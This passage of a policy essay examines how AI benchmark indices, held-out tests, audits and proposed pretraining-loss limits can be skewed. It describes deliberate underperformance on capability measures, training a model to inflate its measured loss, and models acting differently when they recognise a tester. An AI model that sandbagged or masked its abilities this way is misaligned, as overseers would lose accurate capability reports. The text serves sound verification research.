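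By then the firm had revised the index twice. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy, added two tests of office work, and doubled the weight of held-out tests to 40 percent. Three days later it replaced another test and upgraded Terminal-Bench to version 4.0, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. K3 fell from third to ninth place between July and mid-September, a period that includes both revisions, so new American models may not fully explain the drop. K3 scored only 13 percent on the new Terminal-Bench, which probably explains part of it.

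The next revision changed the order of the leading models. The October scores for the earlier version come from Willison.

| Model | Version 4.3, 23 October | Version 5, 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

In four days, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind, only because the tests had changed. A politician could present the wider gap as a collapse in Chinese AI.

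Version 5 was also the first in which most of the weight, 60 percent, was on private tests or held-out answers. It would be easy to conclude that secret tasks had exposed Chinese training on leaked ones. The details do not support this. Kimi's largest deficits were on HLE-Diamond, where it trailed Opus by 37 percent to 68, and Terminal-Bench-Science, where it trailed by 34 to 59. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists neither test as private. With weights of 10 and 15 percent, they account for

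0.10 × 31 + 0.15 × 25 ≈ 7

of the 12 points. Moonshot's own launch table had already shown a 25-point deficit to Opus on the science test.

The choice of tasks within a test also matters. Artificial Analysis has cut its physics test from 70 questions to 40 by removing 30 that seven frontier models had solved in every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72 percent and Kimi 45 percent, a gap of 27 points. If both models can also solve the other 30, the gap on the full test is about 15 points. Removing easy questions is a sensible way to distinguish strong models, but it widens the published gap.

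Economic statisticians normally deal with a break like this by calculating the old and new versions of an index for the same period and using the ratio to join them. This works badly here because the models' scores moved in different directions. Opus's score stayed the same, GPT-6 Astra's rose by 8 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell by 16 percent. Depending on which of the three models an analyst uses to calculate the ratio, K3's old score of 44 becomes 44, 47 or 37.

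A better method is to run old models on the new tests, although the developer of a closed model may have withdrawn it by then. Artificial Analysis also launched a separate Progress Index in October to track capability on one continuous scale. The same model can look quite different on the two indices. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had matched an American model within 93 days on the Progress Index, but was 11 to 12 points behind the leading models on the other index.

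Another weakness is that index publishers choose when to release revisions. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index came out four days after Kimi K3.1 Pro and ranked that model behind GPT-6 Astra. There is no sign that the revision was a response to Kimi, since Artificial Analysis said in early September that it had been working on version 5 for months. It also said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. Announcing revision dates a year ahead would remove suspicion about their timing, but the publisher might then have to keep an outdated test for months.

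### Secret tasks that outsiders can check

Held-out tests are the strongest protection against training on the test, but their secrecy also prevents a country that scores badly from checking whether the tasks are fair, the answer key is right, or the other side's developers have seen the tasks. A government that publishes its tasks to answer these doubts makes them useless for testing the next model.

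Evaluators that keep their test questions secret can publish a sample that resembles them, so that outsiders can judge the questions' style and difficulty. Artificial Analysis has done this with AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and adjusted the public sample so that models perform about equally well on both sets. If a developer trains a model on the sample, the model's score on it should rise above its score on the secret set, which would reveal the training. Outsiders still have to trust that the sample is typical of the secret questions.

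Another option is to publish tasks after retiring them. LiveBench, an academic benchmark, has done a version of this, keeping its newest questions private for a while and releasing older ones. A country with a low score can eventually inspect every task, but possibly a year after the score has influenced a decision. Developers can also study the old tasks to guess what the new ones will be like.

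A cryptographic commitment lets an evaluator prove later that it did not change the tasks. Before testing, the evaluator adds a long random string to the tasks and puts them through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code:

code = H(tasks + random string).

The evaluator first publishes only the code. Finding a different set of tasks that gives the same code is practically impossible, and the random string stops outsiders from confirming a guess about the tasks. When the evaluator later reveals the tasks and the string, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches the published one.

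Mathematicians tried something similar in February 2026 with *First Proof*. They published ten research questions with encrypted answers and released the answers shortly afterwards. No government is known to have committed to a secret set of AI tasks in this way.

A commitment does not show that the tasks are fair or that nobody leaked them. Random inspection would help with fairness. Suppose an evaluator commits separately to each of 1,000 tasks, and the country that scored badly then picks 50 at random to examine. If a tenth of the tasks are faulty, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about

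0.9^50 = 0.5 percent.

This seems the most promising compromise because the evaluator would disclose only 50 tasks, keeping the other 950 secret, and neither side would have to trust the other's choice of sample. But it would not detect whether tasks had leaked to the evaluator's own developers.

Rival governments could guard against leaks by each writing half of the tasks. Suppose the American model scores 80 percent on the American half and 70 on the Chinese half, while the Chinese model scores 65 on the American half and 75 on the Chinese half. Either government may have shown its half to its own developers, so the safest comparison uses only each model's score on the rival's tasks, which is 70 for the American model and 65 for the Chinese one. Each side would then be tempted to write tasks that suit its own models, such as tasks that rely on its own language or software. The random inspection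 could expose crude attempts at this.

### Disclosing how many variants a developer tried

Leaderboard operators could ask developers how many private variants they tested before choosing one to publish. This would expose the advantage of picking the luckiest of many, but correcting for it also requires knowing how closely the variants' scores move together. Depending on that, Yang and Chen calculated that 27 related variants require the same correction as somewhere between 5 and 19 independent ones. If the developer of the third-placed model on the Open LLM Leaderboard had tried just three variants, the evidence for ranking it above the next model would no longer hold up.

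A useful disclosure would include every variant's answer to every question, so that an auditor could calculate how similar the variants were. Developers would object that this reveals their research. They could also pad the list with near-identical copies, which would raise the average similarity and make luck look less important. Yang and Chen avoid the padding problem by using the lowest similarity between any two variants rather than the average.

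A developer could get around the rule more easily by repeatedly training one model, using each test result to improve the next version, and then claiming to have only one model. Yang and Chen's guarantees do not cover this case. The public leaderboards they examined also lacked complete records of private variants, so nobody yet knows how well such a rule would work.

### Using several indices

Consulting several indices makes it harder for one publisher or one leaked test to determine the result. It also gives speakers with a stake in the outcome more numbers to choose from, so an official who wants an honest answer should decide in advance which indices to use and how to combine them.

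Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows why agreement among most indices can mislead. Of the four measures of progress it examined up to April 2026, three showed strong evidence of acceleration, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. The fourth, based on programming tasks from the WeirdML benchmark, showed none. Epoch noted that the three measures concentrated on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and laboratories had worked hardest. The three may therefore have agreed partly because they all gave little coverage to other kinds of tasks. The fourth measure was also limited, because it covered only about a year of models from before the change.

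If n indices have errors of the same size, with a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ between any two, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging four indices reduces the error by 37 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but by only 8 percent if the correlation is 0.8. Four indices that draw on the same popular benchmarks are therefore not much better than one.

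Sponsors with conflicting interests can make errors more independent, but sponsors with a stake in the result can also introduce new errors. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index of cyber defence that includes tests from industry partners, and its launch partners included Nvidia and IBM. Companies that work in a field often know best what to test. There is no evidence that either company influenced a score, but Nvidia sells chips to the developers whose models appear on such indices. Publishing who contributed each test, and how models rank without it, would let readers check whether a partner's test favours developers with ties to that partner.

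### Joint tests and random audits

Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together, which made it harder for either to distort the result. But a joint finding by two allies does little to persuade China. A joint test by rivals would be more convincing because neither could change the method alone.

Arms control offers a precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments had signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons but disputed how to estimate an explosion's size from a distance, partly because different types of rock transmit shock waves differently. Measuring the same explosions gave them a common basis for these estimates, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. AI is a harder case because a model can behave differently when its developer recognises the tester.

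A neutral country could run the tests instead. It would need expensive chips to run the largest open-weight models, and the cooperation of companies that keep their models closed. Those companies could supply a version specially prepared for the tests, so the tester could also buy access anonymously, as an ordinary customer, and compare the results.

Retesting every published claim would cost too much, but random audits can deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Let G be what a developer gains from a false score and P the penalty for getting caught. If auditors check a share q of all claims and catch a false one with probability d, cheating does not pay when

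q × d × (G + P) > G.

Suppose a false score is worth $10 million to a developer, a developer caught cheating loses that gain and pays a $40 million penalty, and an audit catches 80 percent of the false claims it examines. Auditors then need to check just over a quarter of all claims to make cheating unprofitable. Without the penalty, cheating would remain profitable on average even if auditors checked every claim. Developers are roughly in that position now, apart from damage to their reputation, and no international body can impose such a penalty on a Chinese or American laboratory.

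Audits inside a company raise the conflict over secrecy again, this time because the developer has secrets to protect. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

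METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say which ones depended on missing evidence. That arrangement is sensible for readers who trust METR, but a foreign government would have less reason to accept an American organisation's summary of evidence that the government cannot see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Several evaluators are harder to mislead or pressure than one, but all would depend on Anthropic's continued permission.

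### OpenAI's proposed limit and Anthropic's reply

So far, most developers have gained when their models score high. A rule that restricts the most capable models would give some developers a reason to make their models score low.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts:

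loss = − average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69. Better models have lower losses. Perplexity, another common way to report the measure, is e raised to the power of the loss.

Pachocki published results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the models' loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that the data give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". This puts OpenAI at some disadvantage, although the disclosure also advertised its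 progress to investors.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its loss curve and listing three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to reason and carry out tasks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reproduces figures that show the problem.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
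|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit that prohibited losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection was that developers can move the number by changing how they train their models or format the evaluation. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss would be infinite.

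Auditors would notice that immediately, but a developer could more subtly train a model to put 5 percent of the probability in every prediction on a meaningless symbol, which its software then ignored. Users would see no difference, but the measured loss would rise by −ln(0.95), or about 0.05. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, this would hide about four months of progress at the recent rate. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Even then, auditors might disagree about whether an unusual training method was gaming or legitimate research.

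The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic also warned that laboratories could use the time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues worry that these unused discoveries would accumulate, and that a company that broke the agreement or a rival that stole them could then make very rapid progress. They still favour the proposal because they expect auditors to catch flagrant gaming and developers to improve the standard over time.

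A developer close to the limit would gain most from a result that made its model look weak. A developer far behind would have no reason to understate its own ability, but it would gain from a limit that held the leaders back. A Chinese laboratory that refused to take part could gain even more. Publishing the figure offers some protection, since a company that wants investors has to look strong to them and weak to its auditors at the same time. But the company can avoid this conflict by advertising benchmark scores to investors and reporting only its model's loss to the auditors.

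Anthropic's answer is to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Lowering all these measures together would be harder than lowering one, and auditors could investigate any inconsistency between them. But there would still be an incentive to underperform deliberately on any measure that a limit depended on. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not their levels. Larsen and colleagues believe a third party could fairly easily create a common dataset.

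### The SAFE AI Act draft and the UN's call for a framework

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft had one Republican backer in early December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

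A limit on growth creates a different incentive from a fixed ceiling, because a higher first score raises the limit for later scores. Suppose the government lets a developer's score rise by 10 points a year. A developer whose true level is 100 has to stop at 110 after a year. If it can inflate its first score to 108, it may reach a true level of 118. Developers would then want to score high on the first test and low on later ones, and the 18-month delay would give them time to prepare. Evaluators inside the company could reduce this problem by retesting older models alongside new ones on tasks the developer had never seen.

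The law would also change what American companies say about China. A company that wanted a looser limit would gain from high Chinese scores, which would support the argument that slowing down is too risky for the United States. Chinese developers would gain from looking far behind as long as that kept the American limit in place. Both would therefore have a reason to reverse some of their current claims when speaking to Congress, although Chinese developers would still want high scores to show customers.

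UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the broadest proposal on 23 November 2026, when he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments' incentives would depend on the consequences of a high score under the framework. A government would gain by hiding its best models if the most capable countries had to accept more inspections, but it would want to display them if capability brought a role in setting the rules.

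A framework could ease that conflict by basing inspections on physical facts such as the size of data centres, which are harder to understate than test scores, and by giving every member a vote regardless of capability. Inspectors would still need to test models trained at smaller sites. The overseers would also need independent funding and protection from dismissal. Otherwise their staff could face the kind of pressure World Bank employees faced over China's rank.
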